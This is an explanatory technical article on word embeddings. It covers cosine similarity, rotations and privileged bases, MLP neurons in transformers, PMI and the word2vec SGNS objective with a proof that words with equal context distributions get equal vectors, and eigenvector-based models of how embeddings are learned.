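# Word embeddings and coordinate axes: why similar words cluster, and what one highly active neuron shows

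## Word vectors, coordinates and neurons

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Language programs use embeddings because spelling is a poor guide to meaning. For example, "cat" is spelled more like "cab" than "dog". A program can compare two embeddings to calculate how similar the words are, and embeddings built from large amounts of text place "cat" near "dog". The technique spread quickly after 2013, when Google researchers published word2vec, a fast program for training embeddings. Today's large language models still begin by converting their input into similar lists of numbers.

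### Vectors and angles

A vector is a list of numbers, and its dimension is the number of entries. One can picture a vector as a point, with the entries as its coordinates, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Nobody can picture 300 dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same as in two.

The idea of giving words coordinates goes back to the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues, who in 1957 described words by scores on three scales: how pleasant a word is, how strong an emotion it provokes, and how much control it suggests. "Heartbreak" came out as (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). Each of these coordinates has a meaning that one can name: the 2.5, for instance, is a low score for pleasantness. A different recipe is to count neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give counts from Wikipedia of how often certain words turn up near four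 others:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector with three dimensions. To compare two rows, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. This is the dot product:

$$a \cdot b = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n$$

The dot product of two vectors is large when they have large entries in the same places, but it also favors frequent words. In these counts, the dot product of "cherry" and "strawberry" is 26,520, and that of "cherry" and "information" is 40,716, so by this measure "cherry" is more similar to "information" than to "strawberry". This happens because "information" is a common word with large counts, which make its vector very long, and longer vectors produce larger dot products. The length of a vector is the square root of its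 dot product with itself, $|a| = \sqrt{a \cdot a}$, which gives about 5,188 for "information" and 60 for "strawberry".

Dividing by both lengths removes the problem. What remains is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, or cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The cosine of the angle between two word vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. "Cherry" and "strawberry" have a cosine of 0.9998, an angle of about one degree, though a table with more than three columns would separate them more. "Cherry" and "information" have a cosine of 0.018, nearly a right angle, and "digital" and "information" have a cosine of 0.996. When people call two word vectors "close", they usually mean that their cosine is high.

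### Axes, directions and rotations

An axis is the direction of one coordinate, given by the vector with 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else. In the table, the "pie" axis is (1, 0, 0). A direction is any vector of length 1, so (0.6, 0.8) is a direction in the plane that mixes both coordinates. A space has one axis per dimension but infinitely many directions.

Each coordinate of a vector is its dot product with the corresponding axis, so the cosine between the vector and that axis is the coordinate divided by the vector's length. A vector can therefore have a large coordinate on an axis and still point well away from it. For example, "information" has a "data" coordinate of 3,982, but its length is 5,188, so its cosine with the "data" axis is 0.77 and the angle between them is about 40 degrees.

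A rotation turns the whole space about the origin. Take two points in the plane, $a = (4, 3)$ and $b = (3, 4)$, and move every point by the rule

$$(x, y) \to (0.8x - 0.6y,\; 0.6x + 0.8y)$$

which is a turn of about 37 degrees. Then $a$ becomes (1.4, 4.8) and $b$ becomes (0, 5). All four coordinates have changed. Both arrows still have length 5, their dot product is still 24, and the cosine between them is still 0.96, so the angle is 16 degrees before and after.

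This works for any number of points in any number of dimensions. A rotation is a matrix $R$ with $R^\top R = I$, where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector alone, so

$$(Ra)\cdot(Rb) = a^\top R^\top R\, b = a \cdot b$$

and dot products, lengths and angles all survive. (Mathematicians call such matrices orthogonal. They include mirror reflections, and "rotation" will cover reflections too unless the text excludes them.)

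Before the rotation, $b$ had two sizeable coordinates. Afterwards it lies exactly on the second axis, so only its second coordinate is nonzero. A reader who saw only the rotated list might conclude that the second coordinate was made for $b$, but nothing in the original list suggests this. Every relation between $a$ and $b$ is the same in both lists.

### Where the vectors live

The simplest way to store word vectors is in a static table, which has one row per word and does not change after training. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) built such tables from a billion words of news text in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. They dropped words that occurred fewer than five times, which left 692,000, and gave each remaining word 300 numbers, for a total of about 208 million. A larger run on 33 billion words used 1,000 numbers per row. One of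 their training methods, skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), adjusts the rows so that they can be used to distinguish a word's real neighbours from random words.

A static embedding gives each word one vector regardless of context, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer device. Jurafsky and Martin say that these vectors usually have 50 to 1,000 dimensions, and that the dimensions have no clear interpretation. In the count table, by contrast, each column corresponded to a word.

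A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current large language models, also starts from a table. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a row for each. The row is then only a starting value. The network consists of a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks: an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the token's vector:

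$$x' = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Layers "read" from it by multiplying it by a matrix of learned numbers, and "write" to it by adding a vector. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After a few layers, the vector for "mouse" in a sentence about laptops will have moved away from the one in a sentence about cheese.

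Many people still call the residual stream an "embedding", but Elhage and colleagues avoid the word because they think much of the vector concerns tokens other than the current one. They also looked for the directions in which the original token embeddings vary most, and found that in large models these take up a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, leaving the rest free for later layers.

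In theory, the axes of the residual stream are as arbitrary as those in the rotation example, because rotating the stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would not change the output. In trained models some coordinates stand out anyway, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) confirmed in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*.

The MLP block is where the word "neuron" fits best. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing what happens inside language models, write the block (under its other common name, feed-forward network) as

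$$s = \sigma(x' W_{\text{in}}), \qquad \text{output} = s\, W_{\text{out}}$$

Step by step:

1. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the residual stream vector into a longer list, typically with four times as many entries.
2. A nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. A common older choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone.
3. The matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the result back into a vector of the original size, which the block adds to the stream.

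The list $s$ after step 2 holds the MLP activations. Each entry is a neuron (or unit), and its value is the neuron's activation. To compute the activation, the network takes the dot product of the stream with the neuron's input weights and applies $\sigma$. It then multiplies the neuron's output weights by the activation and adds the result to the stream. A neuron is therefore one axis in the space of MLP activations, but it corresponds to two directions in the residual stream, one for input and one for output, and each can mix any number of coordinates. The phrase "the neuron's direction" is ambiguous until we name the space. Unless the text specifies otherwise, a neuron's axis here means its axis in the activation vector it belongs to.

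Many recent models use a gated version of the block, which computes two lists of numbers and multiplies them entry by entry. This multiplication also acts on each coordinate separately, so the same definition of a neuron applies.

MLP activations are easy to confuse with the MLP's output, which is the shorter list after step 3. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two by searching Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for the smallest set of units that could account for its choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets of MLP activations were about a hundred times smaller than the sets of MLP output coordinates. They suggest this is because $\sigma$ acts on coordinates one at a time, which makes the activation axes a privileged basis, meaning that the network treats them differently from other directions.

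### Three meanings of "sparse"

Discussions of this subject use "sparse" for three things that have little to do with one another.

"Sparse" sometimes describes a table of counts that is mostly zeros. A full version of the neighbour table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, which Jurafsky and Martin put at 10,000 to 50,000 words, and most pairs of words never occur near each other. "Strawberry" already has zeros under "data" and "computer". Word2vec vectors are dense, with a few hundred positive and negative numbers that are mostly nonzero.

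A sparse code is a representation in which each item strongly activates only a few coordinates, with different coordinates for different items. The idea comes largely from brain research. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, a 2019 review, describes such codes as carrying information in the activity of a small proportion of neurons. It also notes that the literature defines sparsity in several ways, which leads to arguments about which codes qualify. The extreme case is a local code, which has one neuron for each event. A simple measure of sparsity is the average fraction of neurons that are strongly active at once. That fraction depends on the axes. In the rotation example, $b$ went from two active coordinates to one, and reversing the rotation would make both active again.

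People also call a space sparse when it contains very few points for its volume. Cutting each of 300 axes once in the middle divides the space into $2^{300}$ boxes, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. A vocabulary of 692,000 words can occupy at most 692,000 of them. Rotating the axes doesn't change how empty the space is, and a vector in a nearly empty space can still have all 300 coordinates far from zero.

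The space has a lot of empty room, but almost all of it lies away from the axes. Emptiness alone therefore doesn't imply a sparse code in which each vector lies along an axis of its own. Something else would have to push a vector onto an axis.

### The two questions

Words that people use in similar contexts end up with vectors that are close together. Word2vec starts from random numbers and learns only from which words occur near each other, yet "France" and "Italy" end up with similar vectors even if they never appear side by side. Any explanation has to involve the training objective, and in particular pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance.

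The other question is whether a vector with one very active neuron points along that neuron's axis, and whether that should surprise us. This matters in practice because ranking neurons by activation size is one of the easiest ways to look for the part of a network that handles, say, a particular style of writing. Zhang and colleagues recommend the ranking only as a first screen, since a large activation may not affect the output if a later layer cancels it.

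A neuron can be very active without the word's vector pointing along its axis, because activity is the size of one coordinate, while alignment depends on that coordinate's size relative to the length of the whole vector. The vector for "information", for example, is 40 degrees from the axis of its largest coordinate. How surprising a large coordinate is depends on how large the largest coordinate of a random direction tends to be, and on whether anything in training favours the axes over the other directions a network could have used.

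## Why words used in similar contexts get similar vectors

Word2vec gives "France" and "Italy" similar vectors because the same words appear around both, and because its training objective uses no information about a word except the words around it. This property of the objective has a short mathematical proof. Linguists made a separate claim about language, that a word's neighbours reveal its meaning, decades before anyone trained a word vector.

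### The distributional hypothesis

In a 1951 passage quoted in Paperno's (2022) seminar slides, the American linguist Zellig Harris presumed that two morphemes (the smallest meaningful pieces of language) with different meanings also differ somewhere in distribution, so that one can appear in some surroundings where the other cannot. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) asked whether language has a structure that linguists can describe by distribution rather than by, say, meaning or historical change. The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". *Back to Bacon*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls this the implicit slogan of language-model research.

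Brunila and LaViolette (2022) argue in *What company do words keep?* that the two linguists' theories of meaning differed in many ways, though textbooks tend to cite them together. Language engineers took one idea from them, which Peter Turney and Patrick Pantel's survey *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) calls the distributional hypothesis: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. This hypothesis allows for degrees of similarity and for exceptions, whereas Harris's 1951 presumption lets us conclude that two words mean the same only if they share every context.

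### Counts and pointwise mutual information

Word2vec treats the words within a few positions on either side of a word as its contexts. Goldberg and Levy (2014) report in *word2vec Explained* that the program's code picks a random window size for each word, between one and a set maximum, so close neighbours enter the data more often than distant ones.

Suppose that a small body of text gives these counts of word-context pairs:

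| | pet | fur | eat | sauce | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 80 |
| dog | 60 | 45 | 12 | 3 | 120 |
| pizza | 2 | 2 | 40 | 36 | 80 |
| total | 102 | 77 | 60 | 41 | 280 |

"Dog" is 1.5 times as frequent as "cat" in every column, but the two words divide their occurrences among the contexts in the same proportions. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) brings this out. For a word $w$ and a context $c$, it is

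$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}$$

Here $\#(w,c)$ is the count in one cell, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ are the row and column totals, and $|D|$ is the total number of pairs, 280. If words and contexts combined at random, "cat" would meet "pet" about 80 × 102 / 280 = 29.1 times. The actual count is 40, which is 1.37 times as many, and the natural logarithm of 1.37 is 0.32. For "dog", chance predicts 43.7 pairs and the table has 60, which is again 1.37 times as many. The full table of PMI values is:

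| | pet | fur | eat | sauce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.32 | 0.31 | −0.76 | −1.77 |
| dog | 0.32 | 0.31 | −0.76 | −1.77 |
| pizza | −2.68 | −2.40 | 0.85 | 1.12 |

"Cat" and "dog" have identical rows. They would have identical rows even if the two words never occurred in the same sentence, because the comparison is between their neighbours. (A high PMI between "cat" and "pet" means that the words are related, which is different from being similar.)

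The match is exact because a PMI row contains no trace of the word's own frequency. As Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2018), in *What the Vec?*, point out, we can rewrite each entry as

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(c\mid w)}{P(c)}$$

where $P(c\mid w)$ is the share of the word's pairs that involve context $c$. I.e., the word enters only through its context distribution, the list of these shares. If we subtract the row for "pizza" from the row for "cat", $P(c)$ cancels and each entry becomes $\log P(c\mid\text{cat})/P(c\mid\text{pizza})$. Averaging these entries over the contexts of "cat" gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 for "cat" and "dog" and 2.28 for "cat" and "pizza". Allen and colleagues identify word similarity with a low value of this divergence.

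PMI has two well-known defects. First, a pair that never occurs, like most pairs in a large table, has a PMI of $\log 0$, or minus infinity. A common remedy is to replace every negative value with zero, and each column of the resulting table still corresponds to a word. Second, PMI overstates associations based on few occurrences. If a new word occurred once in the example, next to "sauce", its PMI with "sauce" would be about 1.9, well above the 1.12 for "pizza", which occurs with "sauce" 36 times.

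### The training objective

SGNS, the word2vec training method, never builds either table. It goes through the text pair by pair and adjusts two vectors for each word: a word vector, and a context vector that represents the word as a neighbour of another word. Goldberg and Levy suggest a reason for having both. A word rarely occurs in its own context, so if "dog" had a single vector, training would have to make that vector's dot product with itself very low. That dot product is the vector's squared length, which can't be very low if the vector also has to fit other words. After training, users normally keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors.

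For a word vector $w$ and a context vector $c$, the method estimates the probability that the pair came from real text as

$$\sigma(w\cdot c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot c}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For every real pair, the program also draws $k$ random contexts $c_N$ from a noise distribution $q$, and training tries to make the following as large as possible:

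$$\log\sigma(w\cdot c)+k\,\mathbb{E}_{c_N\sim q}\big[\log\sigma(-w\cdot c_N)\big]$$

Goldberg and Levy note that without the random pairs, or negative samples, training could score almost perfectly by giving every word and context the same vector, long enough that all the dot products are about 40. Mikolov and colleagues recommended 5 to 20 negative samples per real pair for small datasets and 2 to 5 for large ones. They got the best results when $q$ was proportional to each word's frequency raised to the power 3/4, which samples rare words somewhat more often than sampling by frequency alone. They also deleted many occurrences of very common words before training, reasoning that "Paris" is an informative context for "France" but "the" is not.

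Each training step moves the word vector towards the context vector of the real neighbour, by an amount proportional to $1-\sigma(w\cdot c)$, and away from the context vector of each randomly sampled word, by an amount proportional to $\sigma(w\cdot c_N)$. Pairs that the vectors already classify well therefore cause almost no movement. The vectors for "cat" and "dog" both move towards the context vectors of "pet" and "fur", so they tend to become similar even though no term in the objective compares them directly.

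### Where the dot products would end up

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out in 2014 what the objective aims at. They collected all the terms that contain one particular pair $(w,c)$. The real text contributes $\#(w,c)$ of them. If $q$ is simply the frequency of each context, random sampling produces the same pair about $k\,\#(w)\#(c)/|D|$ times. Writing $x$ for $w\cdot c$, the pair contributes

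$$\ell(x)=\#(w,c)\log\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\log\sigma(-x)$$

The derivative is zero when

$$\#(w,c)\,\sigma(-x)=k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\sigma(x)$$

and since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=e^x$, this gives

$$w\cdot c=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

With $k=5$, the pair "cat" and "pet" occurs 40 times in the text and about 146 times as a random pair. The best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is therefore 40/186, or 0.22. A dot product of −1.29, which is 0.32 − log 5, gives this probability. For "pizza" and "pet", the best dot product is −4.29. The 3/4 power changes the formula slightly, because the modified frequency replaces $P(c)$.

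The derivation assumes that each dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which would need vectors with far more dimensions than people use. With a few hundred dimensions, training produces a low-dimensional approximation of the shifted PMI table that weights errors on frequent pairs most heavily. On English Wikipedia (1.5 billion words of running text, with a vocabulary of 189,533), Levy and Goldberg found that with $k=1$ the objective was 31.4% away from its ideal value at 100 dimensions and 7.4% away at 1,000. A closer fit didn't always mean better vectors. A table of positive PMI values came within 0.0001% of the ideal but did worse than SGNS on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest" (44.5% correct against 59%).

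Word frequency cancels out in SGNS but not in noise-contrastive estimation, a closely related method. Levy and Goldberg showed that the target of the latter is $\log P(w\mid c)-\log k$, so every entry for "dog" would be 0.41 (the logarithm of 1.5) higher than the corresponding entry for "cat".

### From equal contexts to equal vectors

Neither paper proves that similar words get similar vectors. Levy and Goldberg call the claim intuitive but say they know of no formal proof. When Goldberg and Levy ask why the method produces good word representations, they answer "We don't really know" and call the usual explanation "very hand-wavy". The claim would follow from the formula $w\cdot c=\mathrm{PMI}-\log k$ if the formula held exactly, but with 300 dimensions it doesn't.

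The gap closes if we look at one word at a time. Hold all the context vectors fixed, collect every term of the objective that involves the word $w$, and divide by $\#(w)$. The division doesn't change which vector is best. For a candidate word vector $v$, what remains is

$$J_w(v)=\sum_c\Big[P(c\mid w)\,\log\sigma(v\cdot c)+k\,q(c)\,\log\sigma(-v\cdot c)\Big]$$

The context vectors are the same for every word, as are $k$ and $q$, so $J$ depends on $w$ only through its context distribution, $P(c\mid w)$. "Cat" and "dog" have the same distribution, so they have the same $J$, and any vector that is best for one is best for the other.

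They could still end up with different vectors if $J$ had several maxima. Goldberg and Levy remark that, with the context vectors fixed, the problem is ordinary logistic regression and therefore convex, which excludes separate peaks but leaves room for a flat top. To exclude that as well, take the second derivative:

$$\nabla^2J_w(v)=-\sum_c\big[P(c\mid w)+k\,q(c)\big]\,\sigma(v\cdot c)\,\sigma(-v\cdot c)\;c\,c^\top$$

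Every coefficient in the sum is positive, so if the context vectors span the space (no direction is at right angles to all of them), $J$ curves downwards in every direction and has at most one maximum. With hundreds of thousands of context vectors in 300 dimensions, they very likely span it. "Cat" and "dog" therefore get the same vector, even if 300 dimensions reproduce the PMI table badly.

Real training also changes the context vectors, but the conclusion still holds. If training ends where no small change to any vector improves the objective, each word vector maximizes its own $J$ for the final context vectors. Random window sizes, the deletion of common words and the 3/4 power don't affect the conclusion either, because they only change $P(c\mid w)$ and $q$, and the argument works for any values of these.

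For some words, however, $J$ has no maximum, because it keeps rising as $v$ grows longer in a certain direction. This happens when the direction is at right angles to the vector of every context that occurs with the word, points away from at least one other context vector and points towards none. No such direction exists if the vectors of the word's contexts span the space. They can't span it if the word has fewer distinct contexts than there are dimensions, so $J$ may then have no maximum. In practice, training stops while the vectors are still finite.

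Exactly equal distributions are rare, so the useful result is the one for nearly equal ones. If two words have best vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$, then

$$\|v_1-v_2\|\;\le\;\frac{M}{m}\,\sum_c\big|P(c\mid w_1)-P(c\mid w_2)\big|$$

where $M$ is the length of the longest context vector and $m$ is the smallest curvature of $J_{w_1}$ on the straight line between $v_1$ and $v_2$ (the smallest eigenvalue of $-\nabla^2J_{w_1}$ there). The proof is brief:

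1. At $v_2$ the slope of $J_{w_2}$ is zero. The slope of $J_{w_1}$ at the same point is therefore just the difference between the two slopes, $\sum_c[P(c\mid w_1)-P(c\mid w_2)]\,\sigma(-v_2\cdot c)\,c$.
2. Since $\sigma$ is below 1, the length of this vector is at most $M$ times the summed difference between the distributions.
3. The slope of $J_{w_1}$ is zero at $v_1$ and grows by at least $m$ for each unit of distance travelled towards $v_2$. The distance to $v_2$ is therefore at most the length from step 2 divided by $m$.

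In a two-dimensional example with $k=1$, suppose "pet" and "fur" have the context vector (1, 0), and "eat" and "sauce" have (0, 1). The first coordinate of each best word vector is then the logarithm of a ratio: the fraction of the word's pairs that contain "pet" or "fur", divided by the same fraction for the whole table. The second coordinate is the same for "eat" and "sauce". "Cat" and "dog" both get the vector (0.31, −1.06), while "pizza" gets (−2.55, 0.97), at a distance of 3.5 from them.

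We can add "hamster", a word too rare to noticeably change the column totals, with shares of 52.5% "pet", 32.5% "fur", 12.5% "eat" and 2.5% "sauce". The shares for "cat" are 50%, 37.5%, 10% and 2.5%, so the absolute differences sum to 0.1. The best vector for "hamster" is (0.28, −0.88), which is 0.18 away from "cat". The bound allows a distance of up to 1.08, since $M$ is 1 and $m$ is 0.093. The bound is loose, so I wouldn't use it to predict distances, but it does guarantee that the distance between the vectors approaches zero as the distributions converge.

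Words can have the same vector without being used in the same contexts. In the toy version, a word with 20% "pet" and 67.5% "fur" would get exactly the same vector as "cat", because "pet" and "fur" have the same context vector and their shares add up to 87.5% for both words.

Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024), in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, prove a similar theorem for neural language models. Such a model ends with a second table of word vectors, the output embeddings. It computes a vector for the text so far, takes its dot product with each output embedding, and turns the results into probabilities for the missing or next word. The theorem states that if two words are equally probable in every context, and the vectors the model computes for different texts span the space, then an ideal model has identical output embeddings for the two words. This condition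 is stricter than the one for SGNS. Two words don't meet it if one is 1.5 times as probable as the other in every context, so "cat" and "dog" in the table above wouldn't qualify.

### Where the argument gives out

The argument applies to a word's contexts in the training text, which for a rare word can differ greatly from its real usage. If a word has the same true context proportions as "cat" but only 20 recorded pairs, its observed proportions will typically differ from the true ones by a total of about 0.26, more than the difference between "cat" and "hamster". With 2,000 pairs, the total falls to about 0.03. A rare word also gets few training steps, so its vector may stay close to its random starting point. This is partly why word2vec drops the rarest words. Levy and Goldberg ignored words with fewer than 100 occurrences, a much higher threshold than Mikolov's team used.

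A word with several senses has one vector and one context distribution, which mixes the distributions of its senses. Suppose "rabbit" occurs half the time as an animal, with the contexts of "cat", and half the time as a dish, with the contexts of "pizza". In the toy version, its vector is (−0.32, 0.40), which is 1.6 away from "cat" and 2.3 away from "pizza". The vector isn't the midpoint between them because the context distributions are averaged before the logarithm is taken. It fits the mixture best but doesn't describe either sense well.

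The distributional hypothesis itself fails for antonyms, since the training works as the argument predicts. The vectors capture whether one word can replace another, and antonyms can often replace each other. In Bertolotti and Cazzola's example, a glass of water is half "empty" or half "full". Either word fits the sentence, and "glass" remains the likely noun with either one. If the same held in most other sentences, the two words would get nearly the same vector despite their opposite meanings.

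Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, trained 50-dimensional SGNS vectors for about 70,000 words on a sample of Wikipedia. The word vectors lay in a narrow cone, all with a large positive dot product with their average. The context vectors pointed the opposite way. Vectors from GloVe, a method that fits the logarithms of co-occurrence counts, did not show this pattern.

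Mimno and Thompson traced the cone to the negative samples. At the start of training, all dot products are near zero and $\sigma$ is near 0.5, so each random pair pushes as hard as the real pair pulls. With five random pairs for every real one, the net push drives the word vectors and context vectors to opposite sides of the space. When they varied the number of negative samples from 1 to 15, with ten random starts each, more samples produced a larger average dot product with the mean vector, and the starting point made no visible difference. Window size and the number of dimensions mattered much less. The Levy–Goldberg formula is consistent with this, since a larger $k$, the number of negative samples, subtracts more from every dot product between a word and a context.

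The cone doesn't conflict with the argument, because words with equal contexts still get equal vectors. But it makes a high cosine less informative, since unrelated words also share a large component. For example, two word vectors that each have a cosine of 0.8 with the average direction, and whose remaining components are at right angles, have a cosine of 0.64 with each other. The shared component changes the ranking of word pairs fairly little. When Mimno and Thompson subtracted the average vector, the correlation between the resulting similarities and human ratings fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on one set of ratings and rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on another. A cosine between SGNS vectors is therefore best compared with the cosines of other pairs from the same table.

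### Vocabulary embeddings inside language models

Large language models learn their token vectors while learning to predict the next token, without a separate objective like SGNS, but largely the same logic applies. In the output table, each prediction pulls the correct token's vector towards the vector the model computed for the preceding text and pushes every other token's vector away from it, much as SGNS does with real and random pairs. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, followed this table through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. They tested whether a simple classifier could recognise 35 broad word categories, such as animals, from the vectors alone. In the 160-million-parameter model, median accuracy rose from chance (0.499) to 0.874 by the end of training. All 35 categories were recognisable by step 1,000, less than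 1% of the way through.

Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) derived the training updates for the input table in *Context Staircase*, assuming that all the parameters start out small. The most direct part of a token's update is its frequency times the average output vector of the tokens that follow it. This part therefore pushes the vectors of two tokens with the same followers in the same direction, and the next-token distribution plays the role of $P(c\mid w)$. Earlier words in the text start to affect the updates later, through the attention and MLP blocks. They tested this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 billion tokens, by comparing the cosines between the vectors of the 200 most frequent tokens with the similarity of their next-token distributions. The correlation rose quickly from near zero, peaked early, and then declined to a stable positive level as other information entered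 the vectors.

Some models use a single table for input and output. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that the shared table is more similar to the output table of a comparable model with separate tables than to that model's input table, because updates from the output side dominate early in training.

Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, compared the input tables of two models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, with human judgements of word similarity at 339 points in training. The agreement settled early, and measures of meaning and grammar peaked about 15% of the way through. At the end of training, Pythia's vectors matched human ratings well for similar words, like "car" and "truck" (a correlation of 0.56), but poorly for words that are merely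 related, like "car" and "road" (0.21). The correlations for GloVe vectors were 0.59 and 0.50. The difference may come from the kind of context each model learns from. GloVe uses a wide window on both sides of a word, which captures its topic, so "car" and "road" share many neighbours. Pythia learns to predict the next token, which depends more on what kind of word comes before it.

Word frequency mattered here, as it does for SGNS. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups of 100 and compared each group's arrangement at the end of training with its random arrangement at the start. Only the group of the 100 most common words had lost all resemblance to its starting arrangement. The vectors also kept moving after the 15% point, and the pairs that drew closest together in that period were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals.

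## Groups, directions and circles in word-vector space

Levy and Goldberg's formula doesn't determine which part of the PMI table the vectors preserve when they have only a few hundred dimensions. Recent work answers this question for a model closely related to word2vec. The solution explains several shapes that researchers had noticed in word vectors, including nested groups, parallelograms and circles.

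### A solvable version of word2vec

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified the training objective until they could solve it on paper. Word2vec's loss is the SGNS objective with its sign reversed, so a real pair with the dot product $x$ contributes $\log(1+e^{-x})$ and a random pair contributes $\log(1+e^{x})$. Near $x=0$ these are approximately

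$$\log 2-\frac{x}{2}+\frac{x^2}{8}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log 2+\frac{x}{2}+\frac{x^2}{8}$$

The approximation is quartic because each term of $x^2$ is a product of four vector entries. The method also gives each word one vector instead of two and weights the pairs so that frequent words count for less.

Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of real pairs that consist of words $i$ and $j$, and let $P_iP_j$ be the share that chance predicts. The approximate loss for this pair is smallest when the dot product equals

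$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

This is the difference between the real share and the chance share, divided by the average of the two. It is close to PMI when the difference is small. "Cat" and "pet", which appear together 1.37 times as often as chance predicts in the earlier example, have an $M^\star$ of 0.314 and a PMI of 0.317. The two measures differ more for pairs that rarely appear together. "Pizza" and "pet" have an $M^\star$ of −1.74 and a PMI of −2.68, and a pair that never occurs has an $M^\star$ of −2 and a PMI of minus infinity.

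With these weights, the whole loss becomes a least-squares fit to the table $M^\star$, where $g$ is a constant:

$$L=\frac{g}{4}\sum_{i,j}\big(w_i\cdot w_j-M^\star_{ij}\big)^2+\text{const}$$

The best fit depends on the eigenvectors of $M^\star$. An eigenvector is a list of scores, one per word, that the table turns into a multiple of itself, and the multiplier is its eigenvalue. If $\phi_k$ are the eigenvectors and $\lambda_k$ the eigenvalues, every entry of the table is a sum of products:

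$$M^\star_{ij}=\sum_k\lambda_k\,\phi_k(i)\,\phi_k(j)$$

By a classical theorem of linear algebra, the best fit with $d$ dimensions keeps the $d$ terms with the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. One set of vectors that achieves it is

$$w_i=\big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\phi_1(i),\;\dots,\;\sqrt{\lambda_d}\,\phi_d(i)\big)$$

and any rotation of this set does equally well. The directions that carry the eigenvectors are the principal components of the vectors, i.e. the directions at right angles to one another along which the vectors spread out most. (Eigenvalues have to be positive for this to work. In a table for 10,000 words, 4,795 weren't negative, far more than a 200-dimensional model can use.)

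### Learning one direction at a time

Karkada's team also solved for the path that training takes from small random vectors. The spread along each component follows an S-shaped curve, and it reaches half its final value $\lambda_k$ after a time of about

$$\tau_k=\frac{1}{\lambda_k}\ln\frac{\lambda_k}{s_k^2}$$

where $s_k^2$ is the spread at the start. If the starting spread is 0.0001, components with eigenvalues of 4, 2 and 1 are half grown at times 2.6, 5.0 and 9.2. At time 2.6, when the component with eigenvalue 4 is half grown, the one with eigenvalue 2 has reached only 1% of its final size. The model therefore learns one direction after another, and a large model that stops early has the same vectors, up to rotation, as a smaller model that trains to the end.

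The derivation for random starting vectors is not a full proof, because it discards terms that vanish as the starting values shrink and does not bound them. In word2vec itself, the components mix slightly during training. Changing one factor at a time showed that the weights cause the clean separation and that the quartic approximation hardly alters the learning curves.

For the main experiment, Karkada and colleagues used 2 billion words of English Wikipedia, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. They compared word2vec with the simplified model, and with vectors that they computed directly from the eigenvectors of three tables. The analogy test asks for the missing word in questions like "man is to woman as king is to what?", and the other two rows give correlations with human ratings of word similarity:

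| | word2vec | simplified model | $M^\star$ | positive PMI | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| analogies | 68.0% | 65.1% | 66.3% | 50.6% | 8.4% |
| MEN ratings | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.740 | 0.448 |
| WordSim353 ratings | 0.698 | 0.682 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.221 |

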